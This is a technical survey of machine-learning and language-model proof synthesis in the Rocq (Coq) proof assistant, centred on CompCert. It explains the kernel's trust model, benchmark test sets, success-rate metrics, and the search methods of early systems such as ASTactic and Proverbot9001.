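# Language-model proof synthesis in Coq and Rocq verification projects

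## What has to be proved in a verified software project

Formal verification of software means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A proof covers every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Because these proofs run to thousands of small steps, people write them in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Rocq, called Coq until 2025, is one of the most widely used proof assistants, and the best-known project written in it is CompCert, a compiler for the C language. Since about 2019, researchers have built machine-learning systems that write Rocq proofs. For several years these systems failed on most lemmas from real projects, though they did much better on textbook exercises. In 2026, coding agents, which are language models that search files, edit them and run the checker in a loop, proved nearly all the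 lemmas in some evaluations. This section explains what these lemmas are and what their proofs must contain.

### Statements, tactics and the kernel

A Rocq file consists mostly of definitions (data types, functions, relations) and of statements about them, each with a proof. Take the natural numbers. Rocq's standard library builds them from zero and a successor function `S`, so that 2 is `S (S 0)`, and it defines addition by recursion on the first argument: `0 + m` computes to `m`, and `S k + m` computes to `S (k + m)`. It follows by computation alone that 0 + n = n. The mirror image, n + 0 = n, does not follow in this way, because as long as n is unknown neither equation applies to `n + 0`. It needs induction:

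```
Lemma add_zero_right : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  intros n.
  induction n.
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IHn. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The text between `Proof` and `Qed` is the proof script. Each command in it is a tactic, which turns the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. After every tactic, Rocq displays the proof state, which consists of the goals still open, each with its hypotheses. The proof states for this lemma are as follows.

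| Tactic | Proof state afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | Goal: `forall n : nat, n + 0 = n` |
| `intros n` | Hypothesis `n : nat`. Goal: `n + 0 = n` |
| `induction n` | Goal 1: `0 + 0 = 0`. Goal 2: `S n + 0 = S n`, with hypotheses `n : nat` and `IHn : n + 0 = n` |
| `reflexivity` | Goal 1 is closed; goal 2 is unchanged |
| `simpl` | Goal: `S (n + 0) = S n` |
| `rewrite IHn` | Goal: `S n = S n` |
| `reflexivity` | No goals left |

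The main tactic is `induction`, which replaces a goal about every number with one goal about zero and another about a successor. For the successor goal, it supplies the induction hypothesis `IHn`, the assumption that the claim holds for the smaller number. `simpl` computes as far as the definitions allow, `rewrite` replaces the left side of a known equation with the right side, and `reflexivity` closes an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing.

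*Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) explains that a theorem in Rocq is a type, and that proving it means constructing a term of that type. Few people want to write the term by hand, so they write a script of tactics, which guide Rocq in constructing it. At `Qed`, Rocq passes the finished term to its kernel, the small part of the system that checks whether the term has the type stated in the lemma. The kernel does not check the tactics, so a tactic may search at random, call an outside program or contain a bug; at worst, it yields a term that the kernel rejects. Nobody therefore needs to trust whoever wrote the proof. If a language model generates nine wrong scripts and one right one, it has produced a valid proof, and the nine failures have used only computing time.

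Some trust is still necessary. The kernel is software, and about one critical bug a year has been found in Rocq, though a separate checker, `coqchk`, can recheck compiled files somewhat independently. The kernel also checks a proof against the statement as written, so a wrong definition of addition would allow valid proofs about the wrong function. A Rocq file can also assume things without proof, either through the command `Admitted`, which accepts a lemma with no proof, or by declaring axioms. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an account of moving CompCert to the proof assistant Lean, reports that the Rocq original assumes four axioms: proof irrelevance (any two proofs of the same statement are equal), functional extensionality (functions that agree on every input are equal), excluded middle, and indefinite description (one can pick a witness once something is known to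 exist). These are standard assumptions in mathematics, unlike an axiom added just to finish a difficult proof.

### What CompCert proves, and at what cost

A compiler bug can undo any amount of care spent on the source program, since what runs is the compiled code. CompCert's answer is a theorem about the compiler. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states it in terms of observable behaviours: a program may terminate, run forever or "go wrong" (e.g. read an array out of bounds), and in each case it leaves a trace of its input and output. Write S ⇓ B for "program S runs with behaviour B", and call S safe if none of its possible behaviours is one of going wrong. If the compiler turns source program S into compiled code C, then

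S safe ⟹ (for every B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B).

The theorem guarantees that the compiled code does only what the source program allows. Leroy does not require exactly equal behaviours, which would be too strict. C leaves the evaluation order of some expressions open, so a compiler has to choose one, and an optimisation may delete a division by zero whose result is never used. The theorem does not cover programs that go wrong, and it lets the compiler reject a program with an error message, so even a useless compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

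The proof that CompCert preserves program behavior is too large to do in one piece, so it is split by compiler pass. CompCert (2025) lists twenty passes in version 3.16, each with its own proof files, which together translate C through a series of intermediate languages to assembly code. Seven of the passes, including function inlining, constant propagation and the removal of redundant code, start and end in RTL, a language that represents programs as graphs of simple machine-like instructions. The proof for each pass defines a relation between states of the input program and states of the output program, and shows that execution preserves it. Leroy notes that for deterministic languages one can prove preservation in the easier direction, from source to compiled code, by induction on the execution of the source program. Combining the theorems for the individual passes is then trivial, because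 preservation is transitive.

Nearly all the work is therefore in proving the passes and the foundations they share. According to Wang and colleagues, these foundations include machine arithmetic and a single memory model, and changing a shared definition can affect many proofs that depend on it. For example, *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a fork of CompCert in which an analysis added to produce faster code for copying data structures required changes to several aspects of the memory model.

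The first verified version of CompCert comprised 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years of work over five years. It has since grown, and the 154 modules of version 3.17 that Wang and colleagues ported contain 149,038 lines. After the definitions and statements were translated, 4,908 proof obligations remained. Thompson and colleagues put the code needed to verify CompCert at eight times the size of the code that does the compiling. This ratio is the economic case for automating proofs, since a team with the budget to write a compiler may well lack the budget to verify it.

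Thompson and colleagues cite a study of C compilers in which CompCert was the only one without a bug. Berard and Kreckel say, more cautiously, that its bug rate is orders of magnitude below that of usual compilers. The company Framatome uses CompCert to compile software for reactor protection systems, and Rocq rechecks the whole proof whenever someone builds the compiler from its sources. CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover parsing, assembling or linking. It also excludes the final expansion of memory copies into assembly code, which unverified OCaml code carries out.

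### A lemma from the memory model

The theorem `load_store_same`, in CompCert's *Module Memory*, concerns about the simplest thing one can ask of a memory, namely that a program can read back what it wrote. Its statement fits on a line:

```
load chunk m2 b ofs = Some (Val.load_result chunk v)
```

Taken alone, the line is not even true, since nothing in it connects the memory `m2` with the value `v`. The connection is a hypothesis that stands further up the file and applies to every lemma in that part of it:

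```
Hypothesis STORE: store chunk m1 b ofs v = Some m2.
```

If writing `v` at offset `ofs` of block `b` succeeds and turns memory `m1` into `m2`, then a read of the same kind at the same place in `m2` also succeeds, but it does not always return `v`. CompCert's *Module Values* gives the example of storing 0xFFF in a single byte. Only the low eight bits fit, and they are all ones. Reading the byte back as unsigned gives 0xFF, but reading it as signed gives 0xFFFFFFFF because sign extension copies the top bit leftwards. The function `Val.load_result` describes this adjustment for every kind of access and value.

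Almost every name here is a function, type or notation defined in the project itself, unlike `nat` and `+`, which any prover who has seen some Rocq knows. These local definitions come from the two modules already named and from CompCert's *Module AST* and *Module Memdata*.

| Name | Module | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `memory_chunk` | AST | The kind of a memory access: eleven cases that fix size, type and signedness |
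| `val` | Values | A run-time value: an integer or a floating-point number (each in two widths), a pointer, or "undefined" |
| `Val.load_result` | Values | What remains of a value after a write and a read of the same kind |
| `memval` | Memdata | The content of one memory cell: undefined, an ordinary byte, or a numbered fragment of a value |
| `encode_val`, `decode_val` | Memdata | Conversion of a value into a list of cells, and back |
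| `size_chunk`, `align_chunk` | Memdata | How many bytes an access touches, and which number must divide its offset |
| `mem` | Memory | A memory state: cell contents, access permissions and the next free block, plus three proofs that these fit together |
| `valid_access` | Memory | The condition that every byte touched carries the right permission and that the offset is aligned |
| `setN`, `getN` | Memory | Writing and reading a run of consecutive cells |
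| `store`, `load` | Memory | The two operations, each of which returns `None` if the access is not valid |

Some definitions in CompCert's memory model differ from what general knowledge of computers would suggest. A 64-bit floating-point number takes up eight bytes, but `align_chunk` requires its offset to be a multiple of only four. Pointers are stored as numbered fragments rather than ordinary bytes. A memory state contains proofs as well as data, so CompCert has to use the axiom of proof irrelevance even to show that two states with the same contents are equal.

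The human proof, by contrast, is a single line:

```
apply load_store_similar_2; auto. lia.
```

The proof applies `load_store_similar_2`, the lemma just above it in the file, which covers reads of a slightly different kind from the write, provided that size and type agree and that the read has no stricter alignment. When the kinds are identical, these conditions are obvious. The tactic `auto` proves the equalities, and `lia`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, proves the remaining inequality. The proof of `load_store_similar`, on which `load_store_similar_2` rests, is harder. It takes twelve lines and uses earlier facts about permissions, lists of cells and encoding. The main fact about encoding covers six sorts of value, eleven kinds of write and eleven kinds of read, for 726 combinations in all. Its proof uses a custom tactic, `solve_decode_encode_val_general`, which no other project would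 have reason to contain.

Some lemmas in the file take no more ingenuity to prove than n + 0 = n. For example, `setN_default` states that writing a run of cells leaves a map's default content unchanged. Like the textbook proof, its proof uses induction (here on the list of cells), computation, and a rewrite with the induction hypothesis, but the prover also needs to know what `setN` is. It takes measurements to determine how far automatic systems fail because they lack this kind of knowledge rather than because proofs are long.

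### Hammers and proof regeneration

Rocq users had automation long before language models. Apart from tactics such as `auto` and `lia`, the most powerful general tool is the hammer, and the standard example is CoqHammer. Given a goal, a hammer selects several hundred premises, which are definitions and already proved lemmas that look relevant. It translates the goal and premises into first-order logic, a simpler language than Rocq's, and passes them to automatic theorem provers that have been developed over decades. If one of these finds a proof, the hammer uses the short list of premises from that proof to search inside Rocq for a proof that the kernel will accept. Because the kernel checks the final proof, the outside provers need no more trust than a language model does.

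A hammer suits goals that follow from a few well-chosen lemmas with a modest amount of logic. It usually cannot do induction. The principle of induction covers every property of numbers at once, and first-order logic cannot express that in a single formula, so someone has to choose the property and the variable beforehand. A hammer would prove n + 0 = n in practice only because the standard library already contains the lemma. After `induction n`, it can easily prove both remaining goals. The translation to first-order logic also handles badly those parts of Rocq's language that have no first-order counterpart. The external provers cannot use a project's own tactics either, so where CompCert has a tactic to sort through hundreds of cases, a hammer has to find the case analysis itself. Lemmas like `setN_default` are therefore awkward for a hammer, although a student could prove them.

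Researchers mostly use proof regeneration to measure whether a system does better. They take a finished project, delete the human proof of a lemma, keep the statement and its surroundings, and ask the system for a new proof, which Rocq then checks. The new proof need not resemble the old one. Studies differ in what they let the system see. Thompson and colleagues let it use lemmas and proofs from earlier in the same file or from the files it depends on. They exclude anything later in the file because a later lemma may depend on the one being proved, and using that lemma would make the proof circular.

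For `load_store_same`, this means that the system may use `load_store_similar_2`, which gives it most of the proof. The example is extreme, but in general a system that regenerates proofs is given intermediate lemmas that the file's original author had to think of, state correctly and put in the right place. A success rate on such a test therefore measures how well a system fills in missing proofs in a development that experts have already divided into provable pieces. It is not a reliable estimate of the share of CompCert that the system could have written.

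A language model can make choices that a hammer cannot, such as what to do induction on, which project lemma to apply, and when to call a tactic defined only in that repository. It bases these choices on the proof scripts in its training data and whatever part of the project is in its input. Many of its suggestions are wrong, but the kernel rejects any that do not produce a valid proof.

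## The test sets and what a success rate measures

Researchers test proof regeneration by deleting the human proofs from finished projects. Systems that learn from examples also need finished projects as training data, and a lemma used for training can't be used for testing. Some researchers split training and test data by project, so that none of a test project's definitions appear in the training data. Others split the files of a single project, which makes the test easier.

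### Test sets with human proofs

*Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduced CoqGym, the first large collection. It holds 70,856 human proofs from 123 projects, while earlier collections had a few thousand at most. The proofs come from the standard library and the packages on the Coq Package Index that compiled. Yang and Deng split them by project into 43,844 for training, 13,875 for validation (choosing a system's settings) and 13,137 for testing. On average, 10,350 premises are in scope at each step of a proof. The number varies by project, from 661 premises per theorem in InfSeqExt, a small library, to 13,340 in CompCert.

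In *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues (2020) took their main test set from the CompCert compiler. They assigned 90% of its files to training and the rest to testing, then dropped the test files that contained no proofs. This left 162 training files and 13 test files containing 501 theorems. Their system, Proverbot9001, had therefore already seen many of CompCert's definitions and proof conventions. The test is a fair model of a team extending an existing project, but a weaker guide to how the system would perform on a new one. To test that case, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also ran the system, still trained only on CompCert, on three other projects, on category theory, floating-point numbers and set theory.

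To measure how much the choice of split matters, Thompson and colleagues trained their system Rango once with a split by project and once with a split by file, then tested both versions on the same 500 theorems. Rango proved 160 theorems with the project split and 184 with the file split. A variant that received no lemmas or proofs from the project in its input proved 89 with the project split and 127 with the file split.

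*An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller CompCert set to test COPRA, a system that prompts GPT-4 for one proof step at a time. Because GPT-4 was expensive, the researchers used only 118 of the 501 theorems: all 98 that Proverbot9001 had proved and 20 drawn at random from the rest. COPRA proved 57 of the 118 (48%), but this rate does not represent CompCert as a whole, because the theorems Proverbot9001 had proved make up 83% of the subset and only a fifth of the full set. An estimate for all 501 theorems would have to count each of the 20 random ones about 20 times. It would be 11% if none of the 57 proved theorems came from the random part, and 30% if five did.

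CoqStoq is the largest collection, with 196,929 theorems from 2,226 repositories, again split by project. Thompson and colleagues took every open-source GitHub repository whose main language was Coq on 5 November 2023 and kept the files that compiled with Coq 8.18.

| Part of CoqStoq | Repositories | Theorems | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,208 | 181,562 | 2,008,543 |
| Validation | 6 | 4,971 | 53,983 |
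| Test | 12 | 10,396 | 162,989 |

People copy lemmas from one project to another, so Thompson and colleagues also removed every training file containing a theorem whose statement exactly matched one in the validation or test part. This filter would still miss a copied lemma with renamed variables.

The twelve test projects are CompCert, the CoqGym projects that still compile, and some that the Coq community has committed to maintain. CompCert contains 6,091 of the lemmas (59%) and the proof of the four-colour theorem contains 1,341 (13%), while the other ten projects have 25 to 763 each. A success rate on CoqStoq therefore largely reflects performance on CompCert, and much of the remainder is mathematics rather than software, e.g. set theory and Zorn's lemma. The mix of projects affects the average, since Rango proved 83% of the lemmas in PolTac, an arithmetic library, but only 13% in RegLang,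 a library about regular languages.

A language model may have read a public project during its training, so researchers also test on projects newer than the model. Thompson and colleagues used PnVRocqLib, with 688 theorems, and Coq-BB5, with 483. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 theorems from each of these two projects, 100 from a third recent project, coq-wigderson, and 100 from CoqGym. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same 100 from PnVRocqLib and also draws 100 at random from the test part of CoqStoq and 100 from Parcas, which is about the running time of parallel programs and first appeared online on 29 May 2026.

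Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, object that the usual test sets consist almost entirely of sequential programs and data types, and rarely include threads that share memory, which make real verification hard. They therefore took all 4,257 lemmas with finished proofs from the four core modules of Iris, a framework for proving concurrent programs correct. They added 217 lemmas from RustBelt, which uses Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 from RegLang.

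### Obligations generated from C programs

Somebody has already proved every lemma in the sets described so far, so a perfect system would score 100%. There is no such guarantee for lemmas that a tool generates from C code. A programmer annotates a C function with conditions that should hold at certain points, and a tool such as Frama-C uses the code and annotations to generate the statements that need proof, called proof obligations. Automatic provers can prove many of these, and the tool can export others to Rocq.

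*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce et al., 2026) gives an example about a loop that runs through an array. Given that every element processed before index i is a signed 32-bit integer, and that element i is too, the obligation is to show the same for the element at any index i1 ≤ i. A human would consider i1 < i and i1 = i separately. The formal statement is awkward mainly because it also mentions addresses, memory regions and bounds. But it uses only general terms for machine integers and memory, so a prover needs no definitions specific to one project. Success on such obligations is therefore weak evidence that a prover can handle lemmas like CompCert's, which do need such definitions.

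The obligations come from SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools, and Verker, a set of specifications for Linux kernel functions such as `memmove` and `strcpy`. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, by Tu and colleagues (2025), introduced both as tests for Rocq systems and used 60 lemmas from the kernel. Afonso and colleagues used 80. To save costs, they took only 200 obligations from SV-COMP, choosing those with the most terms (between 178 and 703), so the sample is larger than is typical of the original set in terms per obligation. Of the 200, 121 concern loop invariants (conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop), 49 concern assertions in the code, and 30 concern signed integer overflow.

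No human proofs of these obligations are available, and some of the statements may be false. For instance, if a programmer writes a loop invariant that is too weak, it may not imply the condition it is meant to, and then no prover can prove the obligation. Earlier systems had proved 88 of the 200 SV-COMP obligations, which shows only that at least 88 are provable. A system that proves 120 may therefore have missed anywhere from zero to 80 provable obligations.

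### How long the human proofs are

Most human proofs in the usual test sets are short. Zhou and colleagues found similar proof lengths in the test parts of CoqGym and CoqStoq. In both, about 92% of the theorems have a human proof of at most 30 steps, and about 96% have one of at most 50. A system could therefore score about 92% without proving any theorem whose human proof is longer than 30 steps. In the CompCert set of Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 256 of the 501 proofs have ten commands or fewer.

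A few long proofs raise the average to 12.5 steps in CoqGym's test set and about 16 in CoqStoq's. About 8% of CoqStoq's test theorems need more than 30 steps. That is over 800 lemmas, enough to study separately, but a random sample of 100 contains only a handful. The sample that Zhou and colleagues drew has 11 such lemmas, five of them above 50 steps, which is too few to draw many conclusions about long proofs.

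Step counts are also a rough measure of length. Rocq users often join tactics with a semicolon, which applies the second tactic to every goal the first one leaves open. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues mention a CompCert proof of 25 commands that grows to 256 when written without semicolons. A short proof can still require specific knowledge. The proof of `load_store_same` is two commands long, but whoever writes it has to know that `load_store_similar_2` exists.

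### Time limits, hammers and versions

Many studies report how often CoqHammer succeeds on its own, which makes it convenient for comparing test sets. It proved 7% of the 501 CompCert theorems in Sanchez-Stern and colleagues' study, 25% of CoqGym's test set in Yang and Deng's, and 30% of the 100 CoqGym theorems that Kasibatla and colleagues selected. The tool is essentially the same in each case, though its settings differ, so a new system that proves 25% of theorems on CompCert may well be better than one that proves 35% on CoqGym.

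The success rate also depends on how long a system may try. When Yang and Deng raised CoqHammer's time limit from 20 seconds to ten minutes, its success rate rose from 17.8% to 24.8%. Published studies differ even in the kind of limit they use.

| Study | What ends an unsuccessful attempt |
|---|---|
| Yang and Deng | 300 tactics or ten minutes |
| Sanchez-Stern and colleagues | A search limited to six steps deep and three candidates per step, with no clock |
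| Thakur and colleagues | 60 queries to the language model, for most experiments |
| Thompson and colleagues | Ten minutes, not counting the time to load the file |
| Kan and colleagues | 30 retries, each with the error message from the one before |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 minutes |
| Afonso and colleagues | 200,000 tokens (excluding cached ones), five million tokens in all, 30 minutes, or the system's own decision to give up |

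Ten minutes on a 2019 processor and ten minutes on a graphics card are different amounts of computation, as are a query to GPT-4 and a query to a small network. Retries in the study by Kan and colleagues differ from those in other studies because the system receives the checker's error message after each rejected proof and continues in the same session. One attempt at a lemma may therefore include dozens of rejected proofs, and the longest took almost six hours.

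Success rates also depend on whether a system calls a hammer. Proverbot9001 proved 19% of its test set without CoqHammer and 28% with it. Yang and Deng's system went from 12% to 30% with a hammer, although the hammer alone could prove most of that 30%. Cobblestone, by Kasibatla and colleagues, has CoqHammer built in. It tries the hammer first on the whole lemma and later on the smaller goals that a language model's proof attempt leaves open. A table that compares Cobblestone's rate with Yang and Deng's 12% therefore compares a system that uses a hammer with one run without it.

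A project written for one version of Rocq often fails to compile with another, and its lemmas then drop out of the test. The 2024 system Graph2Tac works only with version 8.11, and most of CoqStoq's test projects had been in its training data, so Thompson and colleagues could compare it fairly with Rango on just 496 of the 10,396 theorems. Zhou and colleagues ported an older system, PALM, from Rocq versions 8.10–8.12 to 8.18, and could not evaluate it reliably on seven of their 100 CoqStoq lemmas. When they ran Cobblestone on its own 100 lemmas from PnVRocqLib, only 71 passed its preparatory stage. It proved 38, which is 54% of those 71 and 38% of the original 100. The published rate had been about 44%.

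Despite these difficulties, a team can meaningfully compare two systems by running both on the same lemmas, with the same Rocq version and similar limits. Success rates collected from separate papers cannot be used to rank systems.

### Pass@k and trial success

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same system may prove a lemma today and fail on it tomorrow. Researchers who run each lemma several times can report two different rates. Pass@k is the share of lemmas that the system proves at least once in k attempts. Trial success is the share of all single attempts that succeed. If an attempt at lemma i succeeds with probability p_i, and attempts are independent, the expected values over N lemmas are

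trial success = (1/N) · Σ p_i

pass@k = (1/N) · Σ (1 − (1 − p_i)^k).

A system that always proves 80% of the lemmas and proves each of the other 20% with probability 0.3 on each attempt would have a trial success of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86%. The chance that it fails all ten attempts on one of the harder lemmas is 0.7^10, about 0.028, so its pass@10 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.972 = 99.4%. Two attempts per lemma already give 90.2%, and five give 96.6%.

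If a system always proves the same 86% of the lemmas and never proves the rest, its trial success and pass@10 are both 86%, and more attempts would only waste computing time. The gap between the two rates shows how much a system gains from repeated attempts. For RAIN, the system of Zhou and colleagues, the gap was wide with a weak language model (37% trial success and 55% pass@10 with Qwen3.5-Flash) and narrow with a strong one.

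Pass@10 is the relevant figure for somebody who just wants a lemma proved, since failed attempts use only computing time. Trial success is more relevant to cost, or to a user who waits at the keyboard. Comparing one system's pass@10 with another's single attempt is a mistake. Thakur and colleagues add the number of model queries to the measure and call it pass@k-with-n-queries, because an attempt with 60 queries is not comparable to one with several thousand.

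### The sampling error of 100 lemmas

Agents are expensive to run, and many recent studies use samples of about 100 lemmas. In a single run per lemma, RAIN proved 91 of the 100 that Zhou and colleagues had drawn from CoqStoq. Another draw would have given a somewhat different number. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n lemmas, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

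(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.91 and n = 100, this gives 0.838 and 0.952, so the result is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. For the full CoqStoq test set, with 10,396 lemmas and Rango's rate of 32%, the same calculation gives an uncertainty of less than one percentage point either way.

An improvement from 32% to 91% is far too large to be an accident of sampling, but differences among the strongest systems could be. With the same language model, RAIN reached a pass@10 of 94% and the general coding agent Claude Code 93%, a difference of one lemma. Attempting each lemma ten times reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model's random choices, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 100 lemmas.

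The interval covers only the sampling error from drawing on one collection. It doesn't account for how the success rate might change on a project outside the twelve in CoqStoq, where the definitions and style of proof may be quite different. Kan and colleagues avoid sampling error by attempting every lemma of a library, but applying their result to another library is still a matter of judgement.

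The sizes in the following table are those of the full test set, unless it says otherwise.

| Test set | Lemmas | Source | Human proofs known? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqGym, test part | 13,137 | Projects held out from 123 Rocq projects | Yes | Yang and Deng; Kasibatla and colleagues (100 from CoqGym) |
| CompCert, 13 files | 501 | CompCert, split by file | Yes | Sanchez-Stern and colleagues |
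| CompCert subset | 118 | 98 theorems that Proverbot9001 had proved, 20 random ones | Yes | Thakur and colleagues |
| CoqStoq, test part | 10,396 | Twelve projects, including all of CompCert's usable files | Yes | Thompson and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues (100); Kan and colleagues (the 318 of RegLang) |
| PnVRocqLib | 688 | One recent project | Yes | Thompson and colleagues; Kasibatla and colleagues (100); Zhou and colleagues (the same 100) |
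| Coq-BB5 | 483 | One recent project | Yes | Thompson and colleagues; Kasibatla and colleagues (100) |
| coq-wigderson | 100 (sample) | One recent project | Yes | Kasibatla and colleagues |
| Parcas | 100 (sample) | One project from May 2026 | Yes | Zhou and colleagues |
| Iris core | 4,257 | Four complete modules | Yes | Kan and colleagues |
| RustBelt | 217 | Verification of Rust libraries | Yes | Kan and colleagues |
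| SV-COMP | 200 (largest by term count) | Generated from annotated C programs | No; some may be unprovable | Afonso and colleagues; Tu and colleagues (the original set) |
| Verker | 80 (selection) | Generated from Linux kernel code | No; some may be unprovable | Afonso and colleagues; Tu and colleagues (60) |

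## Predicting one tactic at a time and searching

The first learned provers for Rocq built proofs much as a person does, entering one tactic at a time and looking at the new proof state before choosing the next. A model trained on human proofs suggested tactics, Rocq ran them, and a search procedure chose which of the resulting states to pursue. ASTactic, which Yang and Deng published with CoqGym in 2019, worked this way, as did most systems of the next five years, including Tactician, Graph2Tac and Rango. These three also draw on proofs from the project at hand. Coding agents have since surpassed these systems, so success rates from before 2025 are now of historical interest.

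### The search loop

In each proof state, the model ranks candidate tactics with their arguments, and the system runs the best ones in Rocq. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined six such tools in *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers* and distinguished three outcomes. Rocq may reject the tactic with an error, for example because the lemma in an `apply` does not fit the goal. It may accept the tactic but return a proof state the search has already visited, as happens with `simpl` when there is nothing to compute. Or the tactic may lead to a new state, where the model makes its next predictions. When every candidate in a state has failed, the system goes back to the previous state and tries the next candidate there.

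```
search(state, steps_left):
    if state has no open goals: return []        (proof complete)
    if steps_left = 0 or the budget is spent: return FAIL
    for tactic in the model's k best tactics for state:
        new_state = result of running tactic on state in Rocq
        if new_state is an error or is in seen: continue
        add new_state to seen
        rest = search(new_state, steps_left - 1)
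        if rest is not FAIL: return [tactic] + rest
    return FAIL
```

The search is depth-first, so it follows one line of tactics as far as it can before trying an alternative. With k candidates per state and up to d steps, it may have to run up to k + k² + … + k^d tactics. For d = 6, that is 1,092 tactics when k = 3 and about 67 million when k = 20. Yang and Deng found that running tactics takes longer than predicting them, and they allowed ASTactic 20 candidates per state but only 300 tactics per theorem. Such a search can succeed only if the model ranks useful tactics near the top.

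When a model predicts one tactic at a time, Rocq immediately catches a misspelt name or a lemma that doesn't apply. The model also reads the actual proof state before each prediction, so it doesn't have to work out in advance what its tactics will do. But Rocq checks only that each tactic is legal. The tactic `left`, for example, commits the proof to the first half of an "or" statement. If only the second half is true, Rocq accepts the tactic without warning and the new goal is unprovable.

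### ASTactic

ASTactic's neural network reads the goal and hypotheses as syntax trees and builds its tactic as a tree, choosing a rule from a fixed grammar at each node. It can therefore produce tactics that never occurred in its training data, while earlier systems picked from a fixed list. Yang and Deng simplified the grammar to make learning easier, leaving out all project-defined tactics. The network reads at most ten premises from outside the local hypotheses, although over 10,000 are in scope on average. When a tactic such as `simple induction` needs a variable from the goal, ASTactic picks one at random.

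With these restrictions, it proved 12.2% of CoqGym's test set, while the best of the four built-in automated tactics that Yang and Deng tried proved 4.9%. The rate rose from 10.8% with ten candidates per state to 12.2% with 20, then fell to 11.7% with 25. Yang and Deng suspect that the wider search spent too long in unpromising branches.

### Proverbot9001

Proverbot9001 (2020) was built for CompCert, and Sanchez-Stern and colleagues illustrate it with a theorem from that project:

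```
Theorem eval_mulhs: binary_constructor_sound mulhs Val.mulhs.
```

The function `mulhs` builds an expression for the upper half of a signed product. The theorem, stated using the local definition `binary_constructor_sound`, means that if two operands evaluate to x and y, the expression built from them evaluates to a value that agrees with `Val.mulhs x y` wherever the latter is defined. This meaning appears in the goal only after someone unfolds the definition.

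To choose a tactic, Proverbot9001 reduces the proof state to four features: the first symbol of the goal, the name of the previous tactic, the first symbol of the hypothesis whose text is most similar to the goal, and their similarity score. It distinguishes only the 100 most common first symbols and the 50 most common previous tactics. A small three-layer network turns these features into a probability for each tactic name.

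A second model predicts the argument and sees much more. For each of the likeliest tactics, recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, read the whole goal and score three kinds of argument: any token in the goal, a hypothesis, or a lemma from earlier in the same file. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues then multiply the two scores:

score(tactic, argument) = P(tactic) × S(argument, given the tactic).

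The argument scores are not rescaled separately for each tactic, so a less likely tactic can rank first if it has a very good argument. Suppose `apply` has probability 0.5 and `unfold` 0.3, but the best argument for `apply` scores 2 and the best for `unfold` scores 9. The products are 1.0 and 2.7, so `unfold` ranks first.

For `eval_mulhs`, the first three candidates were `econstructor`, `eauto` and `unfold binary_constructor_sound`. Proverbot9001 can suggest the third because it can copy any name from the goal, including a local definition. The search also tried `TrivialExists`, a tactic from CompCert that ASTactic's grammar would not have allowed.

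The training data consisted of 153,402 proof steps from CompCert. Because tactics joined by semicolons are hard to predict, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues split them into separate steps where they could. Without this and similar preprocessing, the system proved 78 of the 501 test theorems instead of 97.

Its search adds three rules to the basic loop:

- It abandons a proof state that is at least as hard as an earlier one on the same path. State A counts as at least as hard as state B if, for every goal in B, A contains the same goal with the same hypotheses or fewer. A proof that finishes A would normally finish B too, so the detour gains nothing.
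- Once it has proved a subgoal, it does not look for a second proof of it when it backtracks.
- It counts depth separately for each subgoal. In `induction n. eauto. simpl.`, where `eauto` closes the zero case and `simpl` the successor case, each case takes one step after the induction. The depth is therefore two, although the script has three commands.

Proverbot9001 proved 97 of the 501 theorems (19.4%) with three candidate tactics per proof state and a search depth limit of six.

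| Candidates per state | Depth limit | Theorems proved (of 501) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28 |
| 2 | 6 | 81 |
| 3 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 |
| 3 | 6 | 97 |

With one candidate, the system runs the top prediction at each step without searching. Search thus more than tripled the number of proofs. It was needed because the model's first choice matched the human command in only 29% of cases, and its first three choices included that command in 39%. If a six-step proof required the human's command at every step, and the steps were independent, the chance of finding it among three candidates each time would be 0.39^6, about 0.4%. The actual rate is far higher largely because most theorems have many proofs. In 49 of its 97 successes, Proverbot9001 found a different proof from the human one, which contained commands it could not produce.

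Calling CoqHammer after every command raised the total to 138 of the 501 theorems (28%). CoqHammer alone proves about a quarter as many, so most of these proofs needed learned tactics to break the goal into subgoals that CoqHammer could prove. ASTactic with CoqHammer proved 48.

Proverbot9001 worked surprisingly well on other subjects. Trained only on CompCert and run without CoqHammer, it proved 17.7% of 514 theorems on category theory, 13.5% of 742 on floating-point numbers and 17.0% of 241 on set theory. These projects may be easier than CompCert, so the percentages don't measure how much unfamiliar definitions reduce its success rate.

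### Estimating the work left

Depth-first search is slow to recover from an early mistake. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the textbook lemma n + 0 = n. Proverbot9001's predictor gives `intros` a probability of 52% and `induction n` 21%, so the search starts with `intros`. The textbook proof also uses `induction n` after `intros`, but the predictor never suggests this combination, which is rare in its training data. The search must exhaust everything below `intros` before it can return to the start, and it runs out of time first under the example's deliberately short limit.

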